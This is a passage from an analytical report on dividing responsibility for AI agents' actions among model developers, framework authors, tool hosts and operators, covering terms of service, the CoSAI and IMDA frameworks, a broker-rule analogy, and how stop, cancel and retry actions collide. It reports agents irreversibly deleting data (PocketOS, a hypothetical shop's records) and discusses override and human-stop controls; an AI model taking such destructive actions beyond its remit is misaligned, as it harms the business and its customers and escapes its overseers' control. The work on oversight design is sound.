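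Among the services on which agents act, the content platform Sanity and the social network Moltbook have especially broad clauses on responsibility. Sanity's *AI Credits Terms of Service* (2026) makes the subscriber solely responsible for actions taken in reliance on AI outputs. Moltbook, where AI agents post and comment, adopted its clause shortly after Meta bought it, according to Financial Express' *How Meta’s new terms of service for Moltbook*. Framework authors often rely on an open-source licence. LangChain, a widely used framework, is released under the MIT licence, which provides the software "as is" and excludes the authors' liability.

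| Layer | Terms | Who bears the agent's actions or mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | OpenAI's business terms of August 2023, now archived | The customer, for all activity under its account |
| Model developer | xAI's consumer terms of April 2026 (Loyal Agents) | The user, who uses the product at their sole risk |
| Framework author | MIT licence, as used for LangChain | Nobody by name, but the authors exclude their own liability |
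| Agent product | Meta's Business AI Terms (National Law Review) | The business, which must also cover Meta's losses from claims |
| Agent product | Meta's updated Commercial Terms, paused before taking effect | The business, "solely responsible" |
| Agent product | OpenAI's Business Hub terms, revised on 18 November 2026 (Digiday) | The business, which gives up certain claims arising from its own agent |
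| Tool provider | Sanity's terms of June 2026 | The subscriber, for all actions taken in reliance on AI outputs |
| Tool provider | Moltbook's terms of March 2026 (Financial Express) | The user, for everything the agent does or fails to do |

None of these suppliers accepts responsibility in its terms for what the agent does. If the medical-supplies shop had agreed to terms like these with each of its suppliers, it would bear the risk of every layer while controlling only its own. Large customers can negotiate better contracts. Loyal Agents notes that a company selling an agent can accept limited duties towards its customers even if the model developer does not. Whether the terms bind an injured outsider, who never agreed to them, is a separate question.

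These clauses also mostly assign liability and specify little about who has to do what. "Solely responsible" determines who pays if the shop's agent deletes 2,340 records, but it does not require anyone to monitor how many records the agent deletes. Sanity's terms do require the subscriber to verify the accuracy of all outputs before using them. Yet the same document sets prices for "distinct agent actions", and a subscriber whose agent acts by itself may have no chance to verify anything.

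Anthropic's updated usage policy, which takes effect on 12 November according to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), shows that terms can be more specific. As Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* describes it, the policy requires a human with authority to review and change Claude's recommendations in high-risk uses such as health, law and finance. A related standard for agents requires a qualified human to observe autonomous actions and stop them if needed. An operator can staff and train for these duties. But the policy leaves the work to the operator, and the person doing it needs enough information from the other layers to do it well. As for tools, under Anthropic's *k12 terms*, written for schools, the company is not responsible for features that third parties offer through its service.

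### Weaknesses that count as intended

Security teams plan around a *threat model*, which describes the attacks a product should withstand and what its maker trusts. If a weakness falls outside the threat model, the maker may call it intended behaviour and leave others to guard against it.

In April 2026 the company OX Security published an account of a dispute with Anthropic over who should secure software for the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic created for connecting AI models to tools. OX argued that Anthropic's software for the protocol did too little to restrict the commands that start a tool, and that this had made many products built on it vulnerable. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected and that developers were responsible for checking what they passed to the software.

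Anthropic has a point, because software designed to start other programs has to run commands, and only a product's developer knows which commands it needs. OX's case is about scale, because a change to the shared software would protect every product built on it, whereas each developer has to add the missing check separately. If 1,000 developers each have a 5% chance of forgetting it, about 50 products will be unsafe. A default restriction that developers can lift for commands they need would probably address most of both concerns, though some products would stop working until their developers adjusted them.

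Similar disagreements arise without any attacker. In Marketing Brew's *Meta’s AI push has made its way into ad creative* (2026), the head of the clothing brand Snag Tights says that Meta's AI tools altered the brand's ads without its knowledge. She worries that the altered ads could mislead customers about what the product looks like. A marketing executive describes a patio ad in which the AI stretched the picture until grass seemed to grow on the paving. Meta's spokesperson says that the company runs these tests on a small share of ad views to improve results, and that advertisers can opt out at any time in their settings.

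An opt-out is a reasonable safeguard if customers know about the feature and the setting works. Snag Tights discovered the feature only after it had changed the advertisements, although Meta switched off the testing when asked. The agency Formada Social says AI features it had disabled came back on. Meta's spokesperson declined to comment on the record about the individual examples, so the agency's claim remains unconfirmed. If the claim is accurate, advertisers have a duty to supervise a tool they cannot reliably switch off.

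### When the boundary is fair

A stack would hardly work if every company in it had to understand every other. A volunteer who publishes a free framework cannot investigate each business that downloads it, and would probably stop publishing if they were billed for every mistake. A database host that tried to judge the purpose of each deletion would have to read its customers' data, block much legitimate work and charge more. The operator often knows best how the agent is used, as the medical-supplies shop did.

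Holding one company responsible also gives it a reason to be careful about what it buys. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that it had not understood the model well. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence. If the regulator had accepted it, any organisation could have escaped its obligations by buying software it did not understand.

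This kind of strictness works best when the buyer can reject the product or demand better information. A tax authority can refuse to use a scoring system, but a small business that finds its customers through Facebook could not negotiate Meta's terms, and National Law Review considers leaving Meta's products unrealistic for most organisations. Reed and colleagues also object that placing the whole burden on one party makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control.

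The defence of these boundaries fails when the party given a duty lacks the means to perform it. Reed and colleagues consider human oversight meaningful only if the overseer has visibility, expertise, authority and the practical capacity to act. Snag Tights had plenty of expertise in its own products, but no visibility until it noticed the altered advertisements. The shop can meet all four conditions when it narrows a credential, but it can meet none of them for the double refund unless the framework displays each request and lets the shop label it.

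The answer can therefore differ between duties, even for the same company. Under the AI Act, businesses that use high-risk systems will have to monitor them, keep logs and suspend a system when they have reason to think it poses a risk. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the high-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Most operators can suspend an agent by revoking its credentials. Monitoring is harder because it depends on what the framework records and what the tools report.

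PocketOS, too, could carry out only some of its duties. It controlled where it kept its token and backups, but perhaps not which operations the token allowed.

Moltbook's terms make users solely responsible for their agents' actions, but the security company Wiz had found that an unsecured Moltbook database exposed more than a million credentials. Anyone who obtained an agent's credential might have been able to post in its name. The agent's owner could not have secured the database and probably would not have known it was exposed.

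## Giving each fallback duty an owner

Suppliers write the terms, so most duties are left with the customer. A better allocation needs a reason for choosing one party over another. Lawyers and economists have proposed several reasons, which often lead to different owners for the same duty.

### Four rules for choosing

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should put the burden of an accident on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Suppose 2,000 shops keep their records with the same database host. The host could build an undo period for $40,000, or $20 per shop, while each shop would spend $500 to make its own copies. Under Calabresi's rule, the host would bear the burden. But applying the rule requires knowing these costs, and every party has a reason to exaggerate its own. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff therefore suggested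 in 1972 asking which party was best placed to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the answer.

Another rule is to give the duty to the party with the most control and knowledge. This seems fair because nobody gets a job they cannot do. In the medical-supplies shop's stack, however, the host has more control over a deletion and the shop knows more about the records, so neither is the clear choice until the host shares its control or the shop shares its knowledge.

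Many people also feel that whoever profits from an activity should bear its losses, which is one justification for making employers pay for harm their employees do at work. This principle is reasonable for deciding who should pay, but it works poorly for deciding who should keep watch. For example, a volunteer who publishes a free framework earns nothing from the shop's agent, yet is the person who can build a working stop button.

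Finally, the law can make one party answer for the whole, including any work it hires others to do. Lawyers call this a *non-delegable duty*. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), the Supreme Court of California held a driver liable for a crash after her brakes failed, although the fault lay with the mechanic who had repaired them. Under such a rule, the shop's customers would have one company to ask, without first having to learn who hosts the database. The drawback is that this company may have little influence over what went wrong.

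The rules are most useful together. Control and knowledge narrow the choice to parties that can do the job, and the duty goes to whichever of them can do it at the lowest cost. A non-delegable duty ensures that the people affected can hold somebody to account even if the allocation was bad.

### The broker that answers for every order

American stockbrokers already work under a rule of this last kind. A broker with access to an exchange can let a customer, such as a high-speed trading firm, send orders there under the broker's identifier. Some brokers used to do this without checking the orders first, a practice known as "naked" access. When the SEC, the US securities regulator, proposed Rule 15c3-5, it said the required checks would have to run automatically before an order reached the exchange, which would effectively prohibit naked access.

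The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires the broker to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, look wrong in price or size, or appear to be duplicates. A similar check for duplicates would have caught the shop's double refund. The broker must keep its checks under its "direct and exclusive control" and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply. SEC staff add that surveillance personnel must receive a report immediately after each trade.

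*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010), which announced the final rule, allows only limited exceptions. A broker may hand over some legal compliance checks to a customer that is also a registered broker and knows more about whoever is ultimately trading, but only after a thorough investigation and by written contract. It may not hand over the credit limits or the checks for mistaken orders, and it keeps all its obligations for any check it does hand over. National Law Review reports that SEC staff narrowed the exception further in 2014, to customers that are not trading for their own account. The staff also confirmed that brokers may use risk tools from independent companies, so a broker can buy the software as long as it keeps control of it.

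Giving a duty one owner does not guarantee that the owner will carry it out. The SEC's first enforcement case under the rule was against Knight Capital, a broker that lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012 because of faulty trading software. Before the market opened that day, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, and nobody acted on them. The SEC also found the chief executive's certification defective. But it did not have to work out which company should have run the checks, and it fined Knight $12 million the following year.

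In an agent stack, the operator most resembles the broker, because the shop lends the agent its credential much as a broker lends its identifier. But a broker controls the system that every order passes through, while the shop's agent acts through the framework author's software and then the host's service. To copy the rule, the shop would need limits that only it can change, in the harness or in the host's settings.

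### Eight roles and one accountable party

CoSAI tries to give every part of an AI system such an owner. Its framework, approved on 26 May 2026, has five layers. AI Business and Usage covers policy and legal compliance, AI Information covers data and access to it, and AI Application covers the product built around the model. AI Platform covers the services that run the model, and AI Model Provider covers how a company trains and documents the model. Because these layers describe kinds of work, one company can appear in several. The framework also sets out eight roles, which the table below matches to the shop's stack.

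| CoSAI role | Duties that matter when an agent fails | Who holds it in the shop's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agentic platform and framework provider | Isolating the agent, main responsibility for safe tool execution | The framework author |
| Application developer | Access controls, input checks, supporting responsibility for safe tool execution | The shop, which configured the agent |
| Data provider | Data quality and classification | The shop, whose records the agent reads |
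| AI system user | Reporting anything unusual | The employee |
| AI system governance | Incident plans, named owners, reviews after an incident | The shop's management |
| Model provider | Testing the model and documenting its limits | The model developer |
| AI model serving | Running the model securely and monitoring its outputs | The model developer |
| AI platform provider | Infrastructure, notice of incidents on the platform | The model developer or its cloud company |

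For each component, CoSAI distinguishes the *accountable* party, which answers for the result, from the *responsible* parties, which do the work, and others that support them. Each component should have exactly one accountable party, so that no jobs overlap. CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Unveils New Agentic Identity and Security Research* (2026) gives the example of an agent that negotiates a financial firm's supply contracts. The agent platform is responsible for the engine that coordinates the agent's steps, the application developer for the limits on what the agent may agree to, and the firm for setting the business rules and deciding when a person must step in. Everyone should know in advance whose failure it would be if the agent accepted terms it had no authority to accept.

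The framework is less clear about tool calls. Its list of roles gives the framework provider "primary responsibility" for safety controls around tool execution and the application developer a "supporting" one. But a table in its appendix makes the application developer accountable for "AI Plugins & Data Connections", with only support from the framework provider. One sensible reading is that the framework author answers for whether the deletion check works, and the shop for the limit it enters. The framework author should also own the case where the shop enters no limit, because only the author chooses what the software does by default. The safest default is to refuse bulk deletions until someone sets a limit.

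CoSAI's table of cloud arrangements also departs from the principle of one accountable party. Where a customer rents only basic infrastructure, the table marks the application layer as both "customer-owned", meaning the customer is fully accountable, and "provider-managed", meaning the provider owns and operates it. A shop and its supplier could each cite the table to argue that the other is accountable.

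CoSAI's most concrete duties concern human intervention. Every autonomous agent must have an immediate override, which the application developer builds under a policy set by the organisation. Example response times range from ten seconds for halting an agent after a safety violation to five minutes for redirecting one that is approaching a boundary. PocketOS's data disappeared in nine seconds, so even a ten-second halt might have come too late. For fast, irreversible actions, the check has to run before the command, as it does for a broker's orders.

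CoSAI leaves the consequences for a party that neglects its duties to regulation and contracts, and advises organisations to make sure their contracts provide a remedy at each boundary between layers. It also limits its work to security, so a mistaken deletion with no attacker involved is at the edge of the framework's intended scope.

### Singapore's framework

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's information and media regulator, holds that organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. The government announced the framework at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework resembles the broker rule, but it is not legally binding.

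IMDA's picture of the supply chain is more complete than CoSAI's for this purpose because it includes "tooling providers" alongside model developers, deployers and users. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the revision also separated platform providers from the companies that build systems and apps. But IMDA gives tooling providers no duties of their own. It tells the deployer to settle obligations by contract with outside parties, including whoever hosts an external tool, and to ask for narrow credentials and logs of tool calls. If a supplier will not provide these, the deployer should consider another supplier or give the agent less to do.

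Some of IMDA's advice would have helped the shop directly. IMDA recommends requiring human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, and refusing an action by default when the approver cannot be reached. It also recommends tracking how often and how quickly people approve requests, since someone who accepts every request within a second is probably not reading them.

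IMDA's case study of Dayos, a company that automates office work, shows how an operator might decide which actions need an owner on hand. Dayos scored each kind of IT request by how bad an error would be, whether it could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not touch the riskiest 10%. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, though the case study gives no error rate. A supplier's design can change how much work falls to the operator. By the same scoring, a bulk deletion might need only an engineer's approval at a host with an undo period but be off limits to the agent at a host without one.

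### What happened in the cloud

Both frameworks build on experience with cloud computing, where suppliers and customers have divided duties for years. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest supplier, says it is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which includes maintaining the buildings, machines and basic services. AWS customers are responsible for security "in" the cloud, which includes deciding who may open their files.

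In March 2019, an intruder copied data on about 106 million people from storage that the American bank Capital One rented from AWS. A badly configured firewall let her send requests as if they came from inside the bank's system. One of AWS's services answered such a request with temporary credentials that gave access to far more files than a firewall needs. The bank learned of the theft almost four months later, when an outsider reported it by email.

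Under the usual division of duties, the bank was responsible for the firewall and permissions, and its regulator fined it $80 million. But AWS could have made its credential service harder to trick, and two US senators asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate AWS for this reason. In November 2019, AWS introduced a version that blocks most attacks of this kind by requiring an extra step, but customers had to turn it on themselves.

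The regulator could tell from the dividing line whom to fine, but the line did not put the safeguard where it was cheapest. Thousands of customers had to configure their firewalls perfectly because one supplier's service accepted any request from inside. This is Calabresi's objection to dividing work by who owns which part. It applies equally to the shop's host, which can add an undo period once for everyone. Some AI suppliers have not even drawn such a line. According to CoSAI, AWS had published no shared responsibility model for AI by May 2026, although Microsoft had.

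### A matrix for an agent that deletes data

Suppose the shop's agent deletes the 2,340 records at 4 p.m., and the nightly program that cancels orders runs at midnight. The matrix below gives each fallback duty one owner and one backup. It splits repair into two duties because the host can restore the records, but only the shop can put the orders right.

| Duty | Model developer | Framework author | Database host | Shop (operator) | Employee (user) |
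| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | Trains the model to report how many records a command matched | Shows that number on screen | Owner: alerts the shop | Backup: compares customer numbers at closing time | Reports anything odd |
| Stop | Suspends the account on request | Builds a stop button that also cancels waiting calls | Backup: freezes the agent's credential | Owner: revokes the credential | May press stop |
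| Reach a safe stopping state | No task | Lists unfinished steps | Backup: makes the tables read-only | Owner: holds the midnight program | Explains what she asked for |
| Repair the records | No task | Supplies the log of commands | Owner: restores them | Backup: loads its own weekly copy | No task |
| Repair the orders | No task | No task | Lists the affected records | Owner, with a contractor as backup | No task |
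| Notify | No task | No task | Lists the affected records | Owner, with a contractor as backup | No task |

The host owns detection because it is always running and one alert system can serve all its customers. The framework author might be the better owner if it ran the harness as an online service, since it would then also see the employee's request. The shop has to own the safe stopping state because nobody else knows about the midnight program. Revoking the agent's credential would not stop that program, because it uses its own credential. The host's backup measure, making the tables read-only, is crude because it also blocks new orders, but the host can do it without knowing anything about the shop's business.

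The employee, the model developer and the framework author own no fallback duties here. The employee may notice a problem, but making that her duty would turn her into the moral crumple zone again. The developer's and framework author's preventive work makes the other duties easier to carry out. The shop is responsible to its customers for every duty listed, including the host's.

| Duty | Owner's time limit | When the backup acts | Evidence |
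| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | 5 minutes after the hundredth deletion | At 6 p.m., when the shop closes | Time of the alert; a monthly test with made-up records |
| Stop | 10 minutes after the alert | After 10 minutes without confirmation | The host's log shows that it refused a further call |
| Reach a safe stopping state | 1 hour after the alert | During the second hour | The program's log shows no cancellations |
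| Repair the records | 24 hours after the shop's request | During the next 24 hours | Record counts and a sample match an earlier copy; a restore drill twice a year |
| Repair the orders | 1 working day after the records are back | On the next working day | A list showing what happened to each order |
| Notify | 24 hours after the shop knows whom it affected | On the next day | A list of messages sent and returned |

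These times are only examples, but one can set real ones by working back from the next event that nobody can undo. Suppose the host's alert fails and the shop notices the loss only at 6 p.m. The shop has until 7 p.m. to hold the midnight program. If it does nothing, the host has until 8 p.m. to make the tables read-only, which is still four hours before the program runs. If the program ran at 7.30 p.m. instead, the host could act too late, and the limits would have to be shorter.

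Evidence is more convincing when it comes from someone other than the owner. The shop may say that it revoked the credential, but the host's log can show that a call using it was refused. CoSAI's *Securing the AI Agent Revolution* recommends unalterable records of actions and authorisations. Tests also matter because most of these duties arise rarely. For agents at its two highest levels of autonomy, CoSAI requires emergency-stop test results every month or after each deployment.

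### Where the coalition's roles leave the host

CoSAI's roles cover some duties well in the same deletion case. Organisations monitor how agents use tools, application developers build the override, and the governance role must ensure that an incident plan exists. But none of the eight roles covers the shop's database host. The closest is the AI platform provider, which supplies infrastructure for hosting, training or running models, and the database host does not do this.

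The appendices only partly fill this gap. They make the application developer accountable for connecting the agent to its data, and give platform providers the task of limiting how many requests pass through. Agent platforms supply catalogues of tools for the customer to choose from. All of this concerns the agent's side of the connection. No entry makes the host accountable for delaying a deletion, keeping a backup or restoring one. The list of evidence a customer should demand covers four types of vendor, but not ordinary tool providers. The framework refers to a separate security paper for attacks through tools, but the shop's case involves no attack by the host.

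Repair and the safe stopping state also lack a clear owner. For incident response, one appendix offers a sample prompt for asking a language model to work out who owns detection and containment. The result may be a useful first draft, but it does not bind a supplier that has not agreed to it.

For PocketOS, the framework would have assigned duties to Anthropic, Cursor and PocketOS itself, but none to Railway, whose API lacked the delay. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides the field differently. Its issue brief lists providers of tools and harnesses, as well as third parties that agents deal with, such as merchants. CoSAI could easily fix this gap by adding a ninth role for tool providers to its existing eight. The duties of that role should include at least an undo period, a tested backup and a contact who answers during an incident.

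### Objections to naming owners

A duty's sole owner may lack the means to carry it out. This is worse than leaving the duty's row in the matrix empty, because everyone can see an empty row. For example, the shop can notify its customers only if the host supplies the list of affected records. Each row therefore also records what other layers must provide, and a contract should require them to provide it. If the host refuses, the shop should give the duty to someone else or revoke the agent's permission to delete.

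Adding a backup may bring back free-riding. Suppose a careful owner and a careful backup each miss 10% of failures, independently. If only the owner relaxes and misses 50%, together they miss 5%, which is still better than a careful owner alone. But if both relax and each misses 50%, together they miss 25%, more than the 10% a careful owner would miss alone. The backup's care matters most, so somebody should test the backup with planted failures.

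Charging the owner each time the backup steps in also helps. Suppose having someone ready to answer alerts costs the shop $200 a month, and an alert arrives every two months on average. If the host charges $500 each time it has to freeze the credential, ignoring the alerts costs the shop an average of $250 a month, so answering them is cheaper. If the backup waits until the owner's time limit expires, the two are also less likely to act at once, though the parties still need rules for whose stop prevails.

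Small operators may receive duties they cannot perform. The medical-supplies shop, for example, has no night shift and no security engineer. Like the broker, it can pay someone else to do the work and remain responsible for it. It can also let the agent delete records only during opening hours, which is inconvenient but requires no new staff. Most of the help has to come from suppliers' default settings, because a small shop cannot negotiate with a large host. An undo period that is on by default protects customers who have never read a responsibility matrix. If suppliers won't offer such defaults, which a matrix cannot force them to do, the remaining options are to switch suppliers or to require the defaults by law.

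Agents can also find tools that nobody listed. IMDA recommends letting agents use only approved tool servers and refusing new kinds of action that no approval policy covers. Its case study of Tencent's coding agent describes a trust check on each newly connected server before first use. A list of tools is not enough for agents that operate a computer through its screen because, as IMDA notes, they can do anything a person could do there. For these agents, the matrix should list effects, such as deleting, paying or publishing, and give each an owner whatever tool the agent uses.

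Any list of duties will leave some out, so the parties need a default owner for each omission. The company that runs a service should own any unlisted duty within it, because outsiders cannot see or change what happens there. Under that rule, Railway would have been responsible for the missing delay in its API, and Moltbook for its unsecured database. The operator should own unlisted duties that arise between services, because it chose the combination and gave it a credential.

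Unlike terms of service that leave everything to the customer, this arrangement gives the operator a default duty it can always meet by refusing. The double refund arose between the harness and the payment company, so the shop, as operator, would be responsible for it. The shop cannot see the individual requests, but it can switch off automatic refunds until one of the two suppliers agrees to recognise repeated requests.

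## How stop actions by several layers collide

Even when every duty has an owner, the owners' stop actions can collide. They collide when their combined result is one that nobody intended, or when the result depends on which action came first. Both were true when the host blocked the medical-supplies shop's restoration, since the same block would have done no damage an hour later.

### Stops as commands that can be unsafe

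Nancy Leveson, who studied the Therac-25 accidents, later developed STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method for working out how a system could cause harm before it does. STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses each command using a *process model*, its picture of what the process is currently doing. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives practical instructions for applying the method to real projects.

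Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list four ways in which control can be unsafe: a necessary command is missing, a command is itself dangerous, it comes too early or too late, or it ends too soon or lasts too long. Stop actions are commands too, so they can go wrong in all these ways. The shop may never pause its nightly program. The host may block a restoration, or the shop may revoke a credential a minute before someone needs it for a repair. A freeze on the account may last until the next morning, long after the danger has passed. The notes add that accidents often occur when the process model is wrong, which is likely in an agent stack because each layer has so little information about what the others do.

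Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) also discusses processes with several controllers. Following the psychologist Jacques Leplat, she distinguishes boundary areas, where controllers have neighbouring jobs and a task between them may belong to nobody, from overlap areas, where several controllers act on the same thing and their commands may conflict. In an agent stack, unowned duties arise at the boundaries and conflicting stop actions in the overlaps. Leplat cited a steel industry study in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened where activities overlapped, although these areas made up only a small part of the work. There is no reason to expect the same percentage in software, but the study suggests checking the overlaps first.

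The list of unsafe commands covers them one at a time, so finding collisions also requires checking pairs. If each of five layers has one stop action, there are ten pairs, or twenty cases if order matters. With three stop actions per layer, there are 180 cases. A small company won't check them all, but could sensibly start with actions that move money, delete data or remove access.

### Four forms of collision

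One layer may stop an agent while another restarts it. Suppose the shop's employee presses stop and the framework ends the agent's run. Two minutes later, the shop's scheduling program starts the agent again, because it restarts any job that ends without finishing and cannot distinguish a deliberate stop from a crash.

Two layers may reverse the same act. After the agent deletes 2,340 customer records, the host restores them from its backup while the shop imports its own weekly copy. If the import gives every record a new number, most of these customers appear twice.

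One layer may remove a credential or connection that another needs to finish or undo its work. For example, the host freezes the agent's credential to protect the shop, but the framework's undo routine uses the same credential and can no longer reverse any changes.

A layer may also report that the agent has stopped while a lower layer is still working. For example, the employee's screen might show "Stopped" while the host is still working through a queue of deletions. If she relies on that message and starts re-entering the deleted customer records by hand, the next batch may delete them again.

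### A refund paid twice

Suppose a clinic orders 500 euros' worth of supplies by phone. The employee asks the agent to charge the clinic's card and then enter the order. The payment company is responding slowly that day, and the framework waits at most 30 seconds for an answer.

| Time | What happens | Reason | Shop's balance from the sale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 seconds | The framework sends the charge | The agent requested it | 0 |
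| 25 seconds | The payment company charges the card | The request is valid | +500 |
| 30 seconds | The framework closes the connection and shows "payment failed" | No answer has arrived | +500 |
| 35 seconds | The employee presses stop, before the agent has entered the order | The screen shows a failed payment | +500 |
| 5 minutes | The shop's clean-up program sends the clinic 500 euros | There is a payment without an order | 0 |
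| 10 minutes | The payment company reverses the charge | It could not deliver its confirmation | −500 |

The shop ends up 500 euros short, and the clinic has 500 euros it should not have. Either reversal alone would have been correct. The earlier stops helped cause the reversals. The framework closed the connection, so the payment company could not deliver its confirmation, and the employee pressed stop, which turned an ordinary sale into a payment without an order. If the shop and the payment company then both noticed the mistake and each took back 500 euros, the clinic would be 500 euros short instead.

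Many payment companies refuse to refund more than the original charge, but that check would prevent this loss only if both reversals went through the payment company and referred to the same charge. Here the clean-up program sent a separate bank transfer, which the payment company could not see.

### Revoking access before or after the rollback

The double refund ends at −500 whichever reversal comes first, so a test that only swapped the order would miss it. For other pairs of stop actions, the order matters. Suppose the agent has charged the clinic 500 euros by mistake. The shop is about to revoke the agent's access, and the framework is about to roll back the charge using the agent's credential.

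| Order | Shop's balance from the mistaken charge | Agent's access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revoke access, then roll back | +500, because the payment company rejects the refund | Off |
| Roll back, then revoke access | 0 | Off |

Revoking first leaves the shop with the clinic's money. The table shows a better result for rolling back first, but only if the agent does nothing between the two steps. An agent that is still running may find the clinic's order unpaid and charge the card again a second before it loses access. The balance is then +500 again, and the framework has no working credential to correct it.

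The choice also depends on whether the damage is still growing. If an agent deletes 50 records a second and preparing a rollback takes a minute, waiting for the rollback adds 3,000 deletions. Revoking access first is better in that case, provided somebody has kept a separate credential for repairs. With such a credential, revoking access first would also work for the mistaken charge.

### How retries multiply

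Retrying a failed call is usually sensible. If a call fails 10% of the time for unrelated, momentary reasons, three attempts reduce the failure rate to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Retrying causes problems when several layers each do it without knowing about the others.

Suppose the shop's scheduling program calls the framework, the framework calls a connector, the connector calls the host's gateway, the gateway calls a storage service, and the storage service sends a command to the database. Each of the five layers above the database makes up to three attempts, and the database is not answering. The scheduling program calls the framework three times. The framework makes three calls each time, so the connector receives nine. The gateway receives 27, the storage service 81, and the database

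3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3⁵ = 243.

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, reaches the same figure in an article on timeouts and retries. He worries that the extra load will keep an overloaded database from recovering, and he recommends retrying at only one point in the chain. Agents face a second danger, because a database that does not respond may still be carrying out the commands. If each command adds an item to an order, one request could add it 243 times.

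A stop at the top layer helps less than the employee would expect. Suppose she presses the button during the scheduling program's first attempt, and only that program receives the stop signal. This cancels the second and third attempts, which would have led to 162 calls, but the first attempt can still send up to 81 calls to the database unless the signal also reaches the layers below.

### What a cancel message promises

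Agent software often passes on a stop through a shared protocol. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) gives the current rules for stopping ordinary requests, and Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an optional extension for long jobs. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different suppliers give each other work, and the A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets the rules for this. All three documents distinguish what software must do from what it should or may do.

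| What the caller cancels | What the receiving side has to do | When the work may continue | What the caller learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary MCP request | It should stop work and send no answer | If it does not recognise the request, has already finished or cannot cancel | Nothing, and it should ignore a late answer |
| A long-running MCP task | It must acknowledge the message | Whenever the server decides to continue | That the message arrived |
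| An A2A task | It attempts to cancel | If the task has already ended or cannot be cancelled at that stage | The task's updated state, or an error |

None of these messages guarantees that the work will stop. Such a guarantee would often be impossible, because a server can't unsend an email and a cancellation can arrive after the work has finished. The advice to ignore late answers makes sense for a weather lookup that nobody needs any more, but for a payment, the late answer may be the only confirmation that the money has moved. A careful framework author would therefore log late answers where the operator's clean-up program can read them, even if the agent never sees them.

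When a tool runs over the internet, the framework cancels an MCP request by closing the connection it was waiting on. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* describes this signal as unambiguous because each request has its own connection. The closed connection identifies the request, but it doesn't show whether the employee pressed stop or her internet connection failed. The server must treat both as a cancellation.

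A network fault can make one layer stop while another retries. Under the 28 July revision of the Model Context Protocol, described in *Key Changes* (2026), software can no longer resume a broken connection and has to send the request again with a new identification number. If the connection breaks after the payment company charges the clinic's card but before the confirmation arrives, the framework sends the charge again under a new number. The clinic then pays twice unless both requests carry the same label, such as the order number.

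The rules for long-running MCP tasks make it especially easy to show a false "stopped" message. The server must acknowledge a cancellation but need not act on it, so the task may still run to completion. The framework may delete everything it has stored about the task as soon as it has sent the cancellation. In the previous version, cancelling a task used to return its final state (Model Context Protocol, 2025). According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 revision moved tasks into a separate extension. A framework can still check a task's status after cancelling it. The safest design would show the employee "Stopping" until the server reports that the task has ended, and then tell her whether it was cancelled or completed.

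Even a correctly written program can receive a misleading cancellation error. Documentation for the Model Context Protocol's Ruby toolkit describes a client that sends a request and its cancellation over separate connections, so the cancellation may arrive first. The server may ignore the cancellation because it has not yet received the request. When the request arrives a moment later, the server can carry it out as usual, even though the client has already received an error marked "cancelled". The July 2026 rules remove this particular race over the internet, because the client cancels a request by closing that request's own connection, and the closure cannot arrive before the request.

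In A2A, repeated cancellations have the same effect as one, so two layers do not collide just because both cancel the same task. But the second may receive a "task not found" error if the agent running the task has already cancelled it and deleted its record. A wrong task ID produces the same error, so the caller may not know whether its stop succeeded. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* says to expect no more updates after a successful cancellation, but updates would also stop if the connection broke.

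Requests to stop are safe to repeat, but a request to undo an action may not be, because it starts new work, which has weaker protection against duplication. An A2A agent may use a message's ID to detect a duplicate, but it doesn't have to. If two layers each send a message asking another agent to refund the clinic, that agent may well issue both refunds.

Closing a connection also cancels a request in MCP, but an A2A task keeps running even if every connection used to follow it closes. Suppose the shop's agent has asked an MCP tool to search the stock list and an A2A agent to order supplies. If the framework implements "stop" by closing every connection, the search should end, but the A2A agent will continue ordering.

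### What LangGraph runs again after a pause

A pause for human approval can also cause an action to happen twice. LangGraph, the part of LangChain's software that runs an agent as a series of steps, lets a developer pause a step to wait for a person's answer. According to LangChain's documentation, LangGraph then restarts the step from the beginning when the person answers, so any code before the pause runs again.

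Suppose a single step charges the clinic's card and then asks the employee to approve the delivery date. When she approves it, the step restarts and the agent charges the card again, even though she answered only one question and nobody chose to retry the payment. LangChain warns that repeated code can overwrite earlier updates or create duplicate records. It advises putting lasting actions after the pause or in a separate step, or writing them so that repeating them changes nothing.

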